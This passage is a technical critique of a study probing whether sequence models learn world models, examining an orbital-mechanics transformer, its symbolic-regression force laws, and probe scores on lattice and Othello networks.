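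The network receives and predicts coordinates as tokens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 equal bins for each coordinate, so a bin is about 0.014 AU wide. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues give for this scheme, a coordinate of 1 AU falls into bin 3,570. The network predicts the next position by choosing among bins, which worked better in trials by Vafa and Chang's team than predicting coordinates as continuous numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that the binning caused part of the model's later failure, as discussed below.

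Each sequence has two coordinates for each of 1,000 positions, or 2,000 tokens, so the 10 million sequences contain 20 billion tokens. The model was a 12-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, trained for 25 passes over the data on eight H100 GPUs.

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave the trained network the start of 200 held-out trajectories and let it continue each one from its own predictions. They compared its mean squared error with that of two crude forecasters:

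| Forecaster | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position over the orbit | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ |
| Previous position | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

One step ahead, the transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the previous position. A hundred steps ahead, it is still about 1,000 times smaller, but the uncertainty in the transformer's error (±3.4 × 10⁻⁵) is nearly as large as the error itself.

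The table also shows that a high R² is easier to reach than it sounds. Planets move little in one step, so a forecaster that repeats the previous position already has an R² of 0.998 one step ahead, measured against the average position over the orbit. By the same measure, the transformer's R² is above 0.9999 at one and five steps, and about 0.9997 at 100 steps.

The researchers do not state the units of these errors, but they are probably not squared AU. With semi-major axes of up to 42 AU, guessing the average position should give squared errors in the hundreds for complete orbits, but the value in the table is 0.075. If the researchers had divided the coordinates by 50 AU, so that they ran from −1 to 1, the expected value would be about 0.12 per coordinate, which is close to 0.075. The transformer's typical one-step error would then be about 0.007 AU, or half the width of a bin.

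The description of the test is also inconsistent. The forecasts start from position 500 and run 1, 5 and 100 steps ahead in the table's caption, but start from step 50 and run 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead in the text. The previous-position forecaster's errors are odd too. If it keeps repeating the last position before the forecast began, its squared error should grow roughly 25-fold between one step and five for a slow-moving planet, but it hardly changes. If it instead repeats the true position one step earlier, its error should not grow, but it is about 300 times larger at 100 steps than at five. These problems don't threaten the conclusion that the transformer forecasts orbits well, since it beats both crude forecasters by a factor of 1,000 or more in every column.

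### The probe on the orbital model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues then probed the network as follows:

1. Draw 100 sequences at random and compute the state at each moment. The state has six components, presumably the two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity, though the paper does not list them.
2. Draw 50 sets of six weights from a standard normal distribution. Compute the labels that each set would produce, and keep the set whose labels best preserve the ranking of distances between states, so that states far apart tend to get labels far apart.
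3. Choose one moment at random from each sequence and label it with the chosen weights. This gives a dataset of 100 examples.
4. Fine-tune the transformer and record its predictions as for the row of squares, again with 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Sample 2,000 held-out inputs and compute the distance between the oracle's predictions for every pair. Divide the range of these distances into 20 equal intervals, and in each interval average the distance between the transformer's predictions.

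The second step selects among sets of weights because a single number cannot preserve all the distances between points in six dimensions, and some sets preserve them much worse than others. This selection also changes the derivation above, because the selected weights are no longer independent draws. The mean squared difference becomes the sum of E[wⱼwₖ]δⱼδₖ over all pairs of components, which is a squared distance in a stretched version of the state space. The oracle uses the same selected tasks, so its predictions contain the same stretching and the comparison with the transformer remains fair.

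The researchers used two oracles. The first fits a linear function of the state, which gives it an advantage over the transformer because the labels were also generated by linear functions of the state. The second is a small neural network with two layers of five units, which receives the state but has to learn the form of the function from the data. The results were similar for both, so the linear oracle's advantage does not explain the transformer's poor score.

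The curve lies well away from the 45-degree line. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that the transformer makes similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. Their plot has the transformer's distances on the horizontal axis and the oracle's on the vertical, so the first failure puts points above the line and the second puts them below it. They conclude that the model's inductive bias is not towards the Newtonian state. They give no single number for the size of the gap.

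It is not entirely clear which network produced the curve. In the July 2025 version, Vafa, Chang and colleagues attribute it to a network trained only on six-month steps, with 1 million sequences and 2 billion tokens. A later version drops this remark and describes only the larger training run. They report similar results for both networks, so the conclusion probably does not depend on which one produced the curve.

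### How much each part of the state counts

The distance between two states combines differences in position (in AU), speed and mass. The paper does not specify whether the researchers rescaled the six components before computing the labels, and the meaning of the result depends on whether they did.

The table shows the estimated shares of the average squared distance between two planets' states that come from position (in AU), velocity (in AU per year) and mass (in solar masses). The estimates are based on the training distributions and assume that the planets are at random moments in two randomly chosen systems, with randomly oriented orbits.

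| Part of the state | Share in these raw units | Share if each component has the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 97.9% | 33.3% |
| Relative velocity | 1.9% | 33.3% |
| Mass of the star | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Mass of the planet | less than 0.00000001% | 16.7% |

In raw units, the planet's mass adds almost nothing to the distance. The heaviest and lightest planets in the simulation differ by 0.001 solar masses, which counts as much as a shift of 0.001 AU, or one fourteenth of a bin's width. A network that tracked only the planet's position would come very close to the oracle.

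That would make the transformer's failure worse, but less informative about whether it learned Newtonian mechanics. The planet's current position is part of the input, so the network would have failed to learn an almost linear function of coordinates it had just received, given 100 examples. A likely cause, which has little to do with mechanics, would be the input encoding, in which neighbouring bins are unrelated tokens when training begins.

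If the researchers gave each component the same spread, the result is better evidence about the Newtonian state, because a network then has to work out velocity and mass to match the oracle. The planet's mass would still explain little of the gap. If a network ignored that mass but got everything else right, its average squared distance would be a sixth too small, and its typical distances about 9% too small. Whether a network could infer that mass from positions at all matters more for the force experiments.

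Both axes of the plot run from 0 to 4. In raw units, with weights of variance 1, two of the oracle's predictions would typically differ by about 37, so the researchers must have rescaled something. If they rescaled the six components separately, the right-hand column of the table applies. If they rescaled only the finished labels, position still accounts for nearly all of the distance. The plot is compatible with either.

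### A version with two bodies of similar mass

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also considered whether their simulated solar systems made the task unfairly hard. A planet much lighter than its star hardly moves the star, so the data contain little information about the planet's mass. They therefore trained another transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with both masses between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² solar masses, and recorded positions relative to the pair's centre of mass. The results were nearly identical.

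The paper also reports an easier extrapolation test, which gives the network labels for two randomly chosen moments in each sequence and has it predict the labels for the rest of that trajectory. Masses do not change along a trajectory, so in a linear task they add the same amount to every label in it. A network can learn that amount from the two labelled moments without inferring any mass from the motion. The points still lie away from the 45-degree line.

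This variant weakens the objection that the network failed only because it could not infer the masses. Other explanations remain possible, because the researchers report no change to the binned coordinates or the fine-tuning procedure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), which replicates the orbital experiment, attributes the failure to fine-tuning itself (discussed below).

A comparison with a network that had no pretraining would have helped to separate these explanations. For the row of squares and for Othello, Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran the probe on networks with random weights and no pretraining, which measures how much of a score comes from the architecture and fine-tuning alone. They report no such comparison for the orbits. If a transformer without pretraining produced the same curve, pretraining on 20 billion tokens would have given the network no useful bias towards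 the state. If it produced a much worse curve, the pretrained network would have learned something about the state despite its distance from the oracle.

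## The force laws implied by the orbital model

The synthetic tasks in the last section were random linear functions of the state, which are of no interest to physicists. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested the orbital network on the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Force is a simple function of the Newtonian state, so a network that extrapolates from that state should be able to learn it. One experiment tested the network's predictions of force vectors for the planets of our solar system. The other, which produced the strange laws of gravity, tested only its predictions of the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems.

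### Force vectors in the solar system

The first experiment used one sequence for each of the eight planets. The researchers labelled a random 1% of the moments in each sequence with the true force vector, or about ten moments per planet if the sequences were as long as those in pretraining. They fine-tuned the transformer for 10,000 steps to minimise squared error, kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data, and had it predict the vectors at all other moments.

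In their plots, the predicted arrows bear little relation to the true ones. They report no measure of the error, but *The Observer Effect in World Models* repeated the experiment and measured it. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the fine-tuned network's forces were off by 81.5% on average, and their correlation with the true forces was 0.05. (A network that always predicted zero would be off by 100%.) On the solar system, the correlation was near 0 for the inner planets and about −0.9 for Jupiter, so Jupiter's predicted arrows pointed roughly away from the Sun.

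Vafa, Chang and colleagues scaled the vectors so that the longest in each sequence had length 1. The force on a planet of mass m is GMm/r², and the largest force in the sequence is GMm/r_min², where r_min is the closest approach. Dividing one by the other leaves

scaled force = (r_min/r)².

The scaling cancels both masses, which matters for an objection discussed below, and removes most of the variation with distance. Over a year, the length of Earth's scaled arrow stays between 0.94 and 1, and even for Mercury, with its much more elongated orbit, it stays between 0.43 and 1. The Sun pulls on each kilogram of the Earth about 900 times harder than on each kilogram of Neptune, yet after scaling the two planets' arrows are about equally long. *The Observer Effect* criticises the fine-tuning data for having a single star mass and forces clustered around 1, which is what this scaling would produce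 for eight near-circular orbits around one Sun.

The experiment is therefore mostly a test of direction. The Sun is always at (0, 0), so the force on a planet at (3, 4) points along (−0.6, −0.8). The network can work this out from the position it has just received, without masses, velocities or an inverse-square law. Kepler's account would do as well as Newton's, since it also gives the Sun's position. The failure is thus more basic than a failure to discover gravity. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that the network never learned an accurate map of which coordinate tokens lie near each other, so it cannot reliably compute the distance r, let alone 1/r².

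To check that the task was feasible, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave the same labels to an oracle with access to the true state. The oracle was a nearest-neighbour rule that used no law of gravity. For each new state, it finds the two closest labelled states and averages their forces. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit has ten labelled moments, evenly spaced at 36 degrees. The average of two neighbouring force vectors points midway between them, so the oracle's direction is wrong by at most 18 degrees and by 9 on average. Real labels are less evenly spaced, but the researchers report that the oracle predicted the force vectors well.

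### Force magnitudes and the search for a formula

For the second experiment, the researchers simulated 10,000 systems of one star and one planet, with the same ranges of masses and orbits as in pretraining. They used 9,000 for fine-tuning and kept 1,000 for testing, but moved two random moments from each test system, with their true forces, into the training data. The network predicted only the size of the force, because the force always points towards the star. This time they did not scale the forces, because scaling would have removed their dependence on the star's mass.

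Fine-tuning again took 10,000 steps, each on 64 sequences, or about 64 passes over the data. This gave the network far more to learn from than the probe, which used 100 examples. If the researchers labelled every moment of the 9,000 training sequences, as their description suggests, the network received about nine million force labels.

They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that reproduces the network's predictions. Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression only fits the constants of a fixed form. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the program they used. It maintains several populations of candidate formulas, changes them at random, simplifies them, tunes their constants, and keeps the better ones.

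The program received the true planet mass, star mass and distance for 1,000 test points, and the network's predicted force at each. It worked under these settings:

- Formulas could combine the three variables and any constants by addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentiation and inversion.
- A formula could have at most 20 pieces. Counting each variable, constant and operation as one piece, m₁m₂/r² has eight, or ten with a constant in front, so Newton's law was well within reach.
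- The penalty was the absolute difference between the formula's value and the network's prediction, with no penalty for differences below 10⁻⁸.
- The researchers ran the search three times for 100 iterations and kept the formula with the best score, which rewards accuracy and penalises length.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues repeated this procedure for five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. The table gives the resulting formulas, each up to a constant factor. Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's, as in *The Observer Effect*; Vafa, Chang and colleagues do not define the symbols individually, but they name the planet first. The last column gives each formula's range over all possible inputs, except in the first row, where the range assumes the simulated masses and distances.

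| Sample | Force proportional to | Pieces | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | 14 | 0 to about 5 |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | 5 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | 6 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | 7 | −1 to 1 |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | 4 | 0.54 to 1 |

The researchers ran the same procedure on the nearest-neighbour oracle, and the search returned Newton's law for all five samples. The search can therefore find the law with these settings when the predictions are close enough to the true forces.

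### What a strange formula shows

Symbolic regression returns its best candidate for any set of numbers, including random ones, so a strange formula in the table may only mean that no short formula fits. The table therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network holds five theories of gravity. In *The Observer Effect*, forces read off the network's frozen activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. One of the formulas that symbolic regression found for these readings contains an inverse-square term, but another is sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)).

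The reader cannot check whether the five formulas fit, because Vafa, Chang and colleagues report neither how well each formula reproduces the network's predictions nor how far those predictions were from the true forces. *The Observer Effect* doesn't help, since the formula it lists for the fine-tuned network is the first sample's, with the same constants.

There are strong hints that the fits were poor. In units of solar masses, AU and years, G is 4π², or about 39.5. A planet of 0.001 solar masses that circles a star of five solar masses at 0.3 AU feels a force of 2.2. At the other extreme, a planet of 10⁻⁷ solar masses, 42 AU from a star of half a solar mass, feels a force of about 10⁻⁹. The simulated forces span a factor of two billion, but the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 vary by at most a factor of 1.85, whatever their leading constant. The formula for sample 4 is negative about half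 of the time, and the magnitude of a force cannot be negative.

If the search received masses in solar masses, the second formula is effectively constant, because 2.19 m₁ was never above 0.0022 and cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) equals 0.5403 for every planet in the data. (If m₁ were the star's mass instead, the fifth formula would be nearly constant.) The third formula is extremely sensitive to mass. For the heaviest planets, 0.48/m₁ is 480 radians, so changing the planet's mass by a third of one percent can take the formula from its lowest value to its highest, and lighter planets need a much smaller change. Such a formula gives practically arbitrary numbers to different planets, and a search that tries thousands of them will find one that happens to fit noise slightly better than a constant does.

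The constant 8569.2 in the fourth formula is another sign of this. Sine repeats every 2π, so adding 8569.2 is the same as adding 5.22.

The loss functions may explain why the predictions were hard to describe. The force on a planet in the middle of each simulated range (10⁻⁵ solar masses, 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses) is 0.0000025. A 1% error on the strongest force, 2.2, adds as much to an absolute-error loss as predicting zero force for about 9,000 such planets. Fine-tuning used squared error, which raises that number to about 80 million. A network could therefore reach a very low training loss while its predictions for most planets were wrong by factors of hundreds. Training it to predict the logarithm of the force would have given each planet a similar weight and preserved the dependence on the star's mass that the researchers wanted to keep.

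The oracle does not control for this problem because a nearest-neighbour rule has no training loss, so it copies weak forces as accurately as strong ones.

### One network, five samples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample." *Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, omits the "as if". It reports that the model encodes different force laws for different galaxies, that these laws vary with the samples it was trained on, and that models like it are therefore "inherently ill-equipped" to build a robust set of laws.

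The procedure described in the paper's appendix does not support this reading. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer once, selected a pool of 5,000 test points, and drew 1,000 points from it for each galaxy, so the galaxies differ only in their random draws, not physically. The network receives one trajectory at a time and gives the same prediction whichever sample the point ends up in, so it cannot apply a different law to each galaxy. Only the input to the search and the search's own random choices change from one galaxy to the next. The misreading is easy to make because the caption of the paper's table of formulas describes a transformer "fine-tuned to different galaxy samples".

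If the network had learned a coherent but wrong law, such as a force proportional to 1/r, the search should have found that law in every sample, as it found Newton's in the oracle's predictions. Instead, it found five unrelated formulas across the samples. This suggests that the network's predictions follow no short formula in the two masses and the distance, or follow one too loosely for the search to find it. The predictions might still depend on something the search did not receive, such as the planet's direction from the star or the length of the time step.

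### A planet's path does not reveal its mass

A more fundamental difficulty with the magnitude experiment is that a planet's acceleration, GM/r², does not depend on its own mass. A pebble and a planet that start from the same place with the same velocity therefore follow the same path around the star. Liu and colleagues write the equation of motion for their simulated orbits in this form, in which G and the star's mass appear only as a product.

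For example, a planet of 10⁻⁷ solar masses and a planet of 10⁻³ solar masses, in separate systems, could each follow a circular orbit 1 AU from a star like the Sun. Their position sequences would be identical, but the forces would be 0.000004 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of 10,000. A learner that receives only positions therefore cannot determine which force is right.

Astronomers can work out Jupiter's mass by watching its moons, because a planet's mass affects the motion of other bodies. The simulation has no moons, and it leaves out the pull of planets on each other and on the star. It also draws each planet's mass independently of its orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from a statistical pattern either.

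This creates a problem for the method's definition of a world model as a rule that assigns each input sequence to one state. In these data, one sequence of positions is compatible with every planet mass in the simulated range, so no rule can assign it to a single Newtonian state that includes the planet's mass. The oracle receives that mass directly, but the transformer cannot infer it from the motion.

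To judge how much of the failure comes from not knowing the planet's mass, we can consider a network that has learned everything else in Newton's account. To minimise squared error, it should assume the average planet mass (about 0.00011 solar masses) and predict a force of 0.0043 M/r² for a star of M solar masses. The search should then return m₂/r², which is Newton's law without the planet's mass and has only eight pieces even with a constant in front.

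None of the five formulas resembles this. Only the first combines the distance with the star's mass, and it gets the effect of both wrong. Apart from its oscillating sine factor, it equals r/(1 + m₂r), which grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier. Three of the others contain the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from its path. Newton's full law therefore can't be recovered from motion alone, but a network that understood the rest well would have produced a recognisable part of it.

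### The safeguards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues scaled the force vectors as one precaution, which completely removes this objection for the first experiment because both masses drop out. The network still failed in that experiment, but the task has little to do with the inverse-square law.

As a precaution, the second experiment included two labelled moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so only the distance can change the force, and the labels make the task solvable in principle. If the force on a planet is 0.04 at 1 AU, a learner using the inverse-square law can calculate that it is 0.04/1.25² = 0.0256 at 1.25 AU without either mass. But the network doesn't receive the labels as input when it makes its predictions. It has to store a separate constant in its weights for each of 1,000 systems, recognise the system later from its trajectory,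 and apply the right constant, so the experiment is partly a test of memory. In a version of the experiment on language models, the researchers put the labels in the prompt, which removes the need to memorise them.

They also tested only on the 5,000 moments whose states were closest to states in the training data, so that the network would not have to extrapolate far. This probably made the test easier than it sounds. A planet 42 AU from a star like the Sun moves only about 0.02 AU in a week, so the moments just before and after a labelled one have nearly the same state and force. Many of the 5,000 moments probably fall just before or after a labelled one, and the network could get these almost right by repeating that moment's label.

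The oracle probably relied on labelled moments from the same orbit. Planet masses differ by at most 0.001 solar masses, so they barely affect the distance between two states, but they can change the force 10,000-fold. A nearest-neighbour rule that compared planets in different systems would often pair a light planet with a heavy one and predict far too large a force. The rule works well when the neighbours come from the same orbit, because the planet's mass is then the same. Standardising the masses would not help much, because planets of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ solar masses would still be only about 0.05 standard deviations apart. The oracle's recovery of Newton's law may therefore owe more to the labelled moments than to its access to the state.

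If the test did favour slow, distant planets, it also favoured weak forces, which squared error penalised the network least for getting wrong.

### Two bodies of comparable mass

The remaining precaution was the separate network trained on pairs of bodies with masses between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² solar masses, which did poorly on the synthetic tasks described in the last section. For these pairs, the motion reveals both masses, because each body moves around the common centre of mass. For example, if bodies of 0.002 and 0.006 solar masses are 1 AU apart, the lighter one is 0.75 AU from the centre of mass and the heavier one 0.25 AU, which gives a mass ratio of 1 to 3. They accelerate towards each other at 4π² × 0.008 = 0.32 AU per year per year, which gives the total mass. The ratio and the total determine both masses, and so the force.

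For this network, the symbolic regression returned a force proportional to

m₁/exp(r),

which Vafa, Chang and colleagues call nonsensical. It is certainly wrong. It contains one mass and not the other, although the two bodies play the same role, and it has a built-in length scale of 1 AU, which gravity lacks. But it is less strange than the five earlier formulas, since the force increases with mass and falls with distance, as it should. Between 0.5 and 5 AU, the formula falls by a factor of 90 and the true force by a factor of 100, though they take different routes between those points. Beyond that, the formula drops much too fast. Since the penalty depends mostly on the strong forces between close bodies, a formula that is roughly right there and near zero elsewhere could score well. The researchers give only this one formula, without a measure of its fit, so it is impossible to tell whether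 the network had learned a crude version of the law or the search had found another accident.

In principle, the rerun removes the objection about mass, but many of its sequences contain little information about the masses. Each body is at least 50 times lighter than the lightest stars in the original simulation, so the two bodies pull on each other only weakly and move slowly. Two bodies of average mass that are 21 AU apart would depart from straight lines by only about 0.02 AU over 500 weekly observations, or one and a half of the bins into which the researchers divided the coordinates. (This assumes that each sequence lists both bodies and that the bins and time steps stayed the same.) In the sequences with six-month steps, which cover about 250 years, the paths bend far more.

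The rerun also keeps the wide range of forces. The product of the two masses can vary by a factor of 10,000 and the squared distance by nearly 20,000, so squared error would again give the most weight to the few strongest pairs. A more informative comparison would have been a small neural network that received the true state and learned the forces from the same data with the same loss. The researchers used an oracle of this kind for the synthetic tasks. If it had also produced formulas full of nested sines, the training procedure would have been the more likely cause. If it had produced Newton's law, the problem would more clearly have been what the transformer extracts from the orbits.

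## What the probe finds in lattice and Othello models

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested one architecture in the orbital experiments, but for the row of squares and Othello they ran the probe on five architectures, each with and without pretraining.

### The two worlds and the five architectures

The simulation picks each move on the row at random from the legal ones. The training set has 10 million moves, in 100,000 sequences of 100. The researchers pretrained separate networks for rows of two, three, four and five squares. The data contain no moves past either end of the row, so the counter's square is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's.

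Othello has no such shortcut. To determine the current colour of a disc placed on the third move, a network has to work out which later moves flipped it. The training set has 20 million games of up to 60 moves.

The architectures differ mainly in how they use the past:

- An RNN (recurrent neural network) keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after every move.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the memory keeps.
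- Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs called state-space models. They also carry a memory of fixed size, but their update rule is easier to train on parallel hardware.
- A transformer has no running memory of this kind. At every move it can consult all the earlier moves again.

After pretraining, the move that a network rated most probable was almost always legal. On the five-square row, it was legal 100% of the time for all five architectures. In Othello, the rate was 99.2% for the RNN, 99.6% for the LSTM and 99.9% for the other three. (The paper's main text says about 90% for Othello, which is consistent with the much smaller training set in its July 2025 version.) The row result is not very informative, because staying put is always legal, but the Othello result is more so, since most empty squares are not legal moves at a given turn.

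### Scores on the row

R-IB and D-IB are hard to interpret separately, so the tables below add a combined score, R-IB + D-IB − 1, which is not in the paper. Under the rescaling inferred earlier, this score is 0 for a network that always gives the same answer or guesses at random, and 1 for one that uses the state perfectly.

These are the results for the row of five squares:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | D-IB, untrained | Combined, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, pretrained | Combined, pretrained |
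|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.10 | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.17 | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.01 | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.16 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.03 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.48 |

Pretraining clearly improved every architecture. The untrained networks did little better than guessing. The LSTM improved most. After pretraining, it gave both sequences the same answer in 89% of pairs that end on the same square, where a perfect learner would reach 100%. It gave them different answers in 46% of pairs that end on different squares, compared with about 50% for a perfect learner.

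The transformer did worst. It gave different answers for a quarter of the pairs of sequences that end on the same square, although the square can be found by subtraction. It was also the only network whose D-IB fell with pretraining.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that scores were high for short rows and fell as the rows got longer, and that the transformer did consistently worse than the other models. In MIT's article on the work, co-author Peter Chang said the inductive bias towards the state was "pretty good" with two or three squares, but the models began to diverge from the real world as the number grew.

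### Scores in Othello

| Network | R-IB, untrained | D-IB, untrained | Combined, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, pretrained | Combined, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.990 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.681 | 0.12 | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.843 | 0.55 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.929 | 0.23 | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.41 |
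| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.896 | 0.36 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.35 |

All models had a worse D-IB in Othello than on the lattice, but four of the five pretrained networks had a higher R-IB. By the combined score, the LSTM did far worse in Othello, Mamba and Mamba-2 did somewhat worse, and the RNN and the transformer did better. The paper's claim that all models did worse in Othello is therefore true only of D-IB.

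Pretraining also had mixed effects. It roughly doubled the RNN's combined score, nearly doubled Mamba's, and made little difference to the LSTM's and Mamba-2's. The transformer without pretraining had the highest combined score of all ten networks, 0.55, and pretraining lowered it to 0.33.

A likely reason is the move-counting shortcut described earlier, which scores well on both measures in Othello. Transformers normally receive each token's position along with the token, so fine-tuning on 100 examples could easily produce answers that depend on how many moves have been played. On the row, the number of moves is little help in predicting the square, and the untrained transformer's combined score there was 0.01. The researchers did not test this explanation.

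If the explanation is right, the Othello scores are a poor measure of how much a network relies on the board. The pretrained transformer's lower score would then not show that pretraining harmed it, because the transformer may just have relied less on the number of moves.

### Next-token coarsening

Vafa, Chang and colleagues propose that the low-scoring networks extrapolate from a grouping of states shaped by the pretraining task, instead of from the state itself. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token, so the network may treat two states alike if they allow the same next tokens. The researchers call this grouping a next-token coarsening. It puts two states in the same group exactly when they have the same set of legal next tokens.

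On the row of five squares, the coarsening has three groups. Square 1 allows R and S, square 5 allows L and S, and squares 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves. In Othello, many different boards can allow the same moves and so share a group. Suppose part of a row is empty, white, white, black, and it is Black's turn. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the two white discs. If the second white disc were black, the same move would still be legal, trapping one disc.

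#### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on one million Othello games to predict the whole board from the moves. During fine-tuning, they measured how often the predicted board was exactly right and how often it had the same legal moves as the true board. Predicted boards often had the right legal moves even when other details were wrong. The Mamba models, for example, struggled to reconstruct full boards, but their boards still gave the right set of legal moves. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves.

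The paper does not provide the baseline this evidence needs. As the example above shows, a board with one wrong disc can easily have the right legal moves by luck. Testing whether the networks' errors avoid the discs that matter for the next move would require comparing the networks' boards with boards that have the same number of errors in random places.

#### Splitting D-IB

A second test uses the probe itself and splits D-IB in two. D-IB₌ covers pairs of different states with the same legal next moves, and D-IB≠ covers pairs with different legal next moves. A network that distinguished states only by their legal next moves would score 0 on D-IB₌ and 1 on D-IB≠, while one that used the full state would score 1 on both.

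| Network | Row, D-IB₌ | Row, D-IB≠ | Othello, D-IB₌ | Othello, D-IB≠ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

D-IB₌ is lower in all ten comparisons, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers report that every gap is statistically significant, but this is hard to confirm from the table for one row. If the uncertainties printed next to the scores are standard errors, the gap in that row is only 1.3 combined standard errors for the LSTM and 1.6 for the transformer. However, both scores come from the same 100 fine-tuned networks, so a test that compared them dataset by dataset could be more precise.

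The gaps are also much smaller than 1, the gap that pure coarsening would produce in a network that relied only on legal moves. They range from 0.08 to 0.17 in the lattice models and from 0.09 to 0.28 in the Othello models.

The scores are easier to understand as rates of agreement. The pretrained Othello transformer gave both inputs the same answer in 85% of pairs with the same board, 77% of pairs with different boards but the same legal moves, and 69% of pairs with different legal moves. These rates would be 100%, 50% and 50% for a learner that used the board, and 100%, 100% and 50% for one that used only the legal moves. The transformer's answers agree almost as often for different boards with the same legal moves as for identical boards, but they also agree well above 50% of the time when the legal moves differ.

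Coarsening explains at most part of the failure, because it only merges states. Two sequences that end on the same square always have the same legal next moves, so a network that relied only on legal moves would have an R-IB of 1. The pretrained transformer's R-IB on the row was 0.483, so something other than coarsening made it give different answers to such sequences.

#### Other explanations for the gap

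On the row, squares that share their legal moves are also close together. If the counter is on each square equally often, the three pairs with the same legal moves (those among squares 2, 3 and 4) are 1.3 squares apart on average, and the other seven pairs are 2.3 apart. A network that tracked the counter's position imprecisely would confuse neighbouring squares more often than distant ones, so it would show the same gap even if it made no use of legal moves. A better test would compare squares 2 and 3, which have the same legal moves, with squares 1 and 2, which are just as close but have different ones.

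In Othello, the number of moves causes a similar problem. Every move fills a square and usually passes the turn to the other player, so boards after different numbers of moves seldom have the same legal moves. D-IB₌ therefore probably compares mostly openings of equal length, and D-IB≠ mostly openings of different lengths. A network that only counted moves would have a D-IB₌ near 0 and a D-IB≠ of about 0.9 or more, which looks like strong next-token coarsening. Comparing only openings of equal length would solve this problem.

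The decline on longer rows offers some indirect support for the hypothesis. On a row of two or three squares, each square has a different set of legal moves. With three, the left end allows R and S, the middle allows everything, and the right end allows L and S. A network that tracked only legal moves could therefore still distinguish every square. On a row of four, the two middle squares have the same legal moves. This fits Chang's remark that the bias was good with two or three squares and worse with more. But longer rows may also be harder to track for other reasons, and a decline that began at four squares would not rule those out.

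### Why a transformer need not keep a full board

Next-token coarsening may look like a strange strategy, because a disc that has no effect on the next move can matter ten moves later, and a network that forgot the disc would then predict an illegal move. This is a serious constraint for a recurrent network. Its memory after ten moves is its only record of those moves, so it has to contain everything that could matter later, including discs that don't affect the next move.

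A transformer does not have this constraint, because it can go back to the full list of moves at every turn. To predict the legal moves after move 20, it can work out the relevant parts of the board from moves 1 to 20, and after move 21 it can start again from the list. Pretraining does not require it to represent the complete board at any point.

The Othello model does seem to compute something close to the board along the way, since *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that linear probes can read the board from the model's activations. A blog post, *othello gpt 1* (2025), suggests that the final output might still not reflect the board because the network no longer needs to maintain an accurate board once it has calculated the legal moves. The board would then be readable in the middle layers but less so in the last ones, which supply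 the features for a new task, so fine-tuning on 100 examples would start from features suited to legal moves. The post offers this as one possible explanation for a pattern in its own linear probes and does not test it on new tasks.

The results fit this account only partly. On the row, the transformer had the lowest combined score of the pretrained networks, and the LSTM, which has to carry the counter's square in its memory, had the highest. But in Othello, the RNN, which cannot reread its input, had the largest gap between D-IB₌ and D-IB≠, so having to store the full state does not guarantee that a network will use it for a new task.

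### Do better scores go with better transfer?

To find out whether the scores matter for more sensible tasks than coin-toss labels, Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three simple functions of the board. After every move of a game, the network had to give a yes/no answer:

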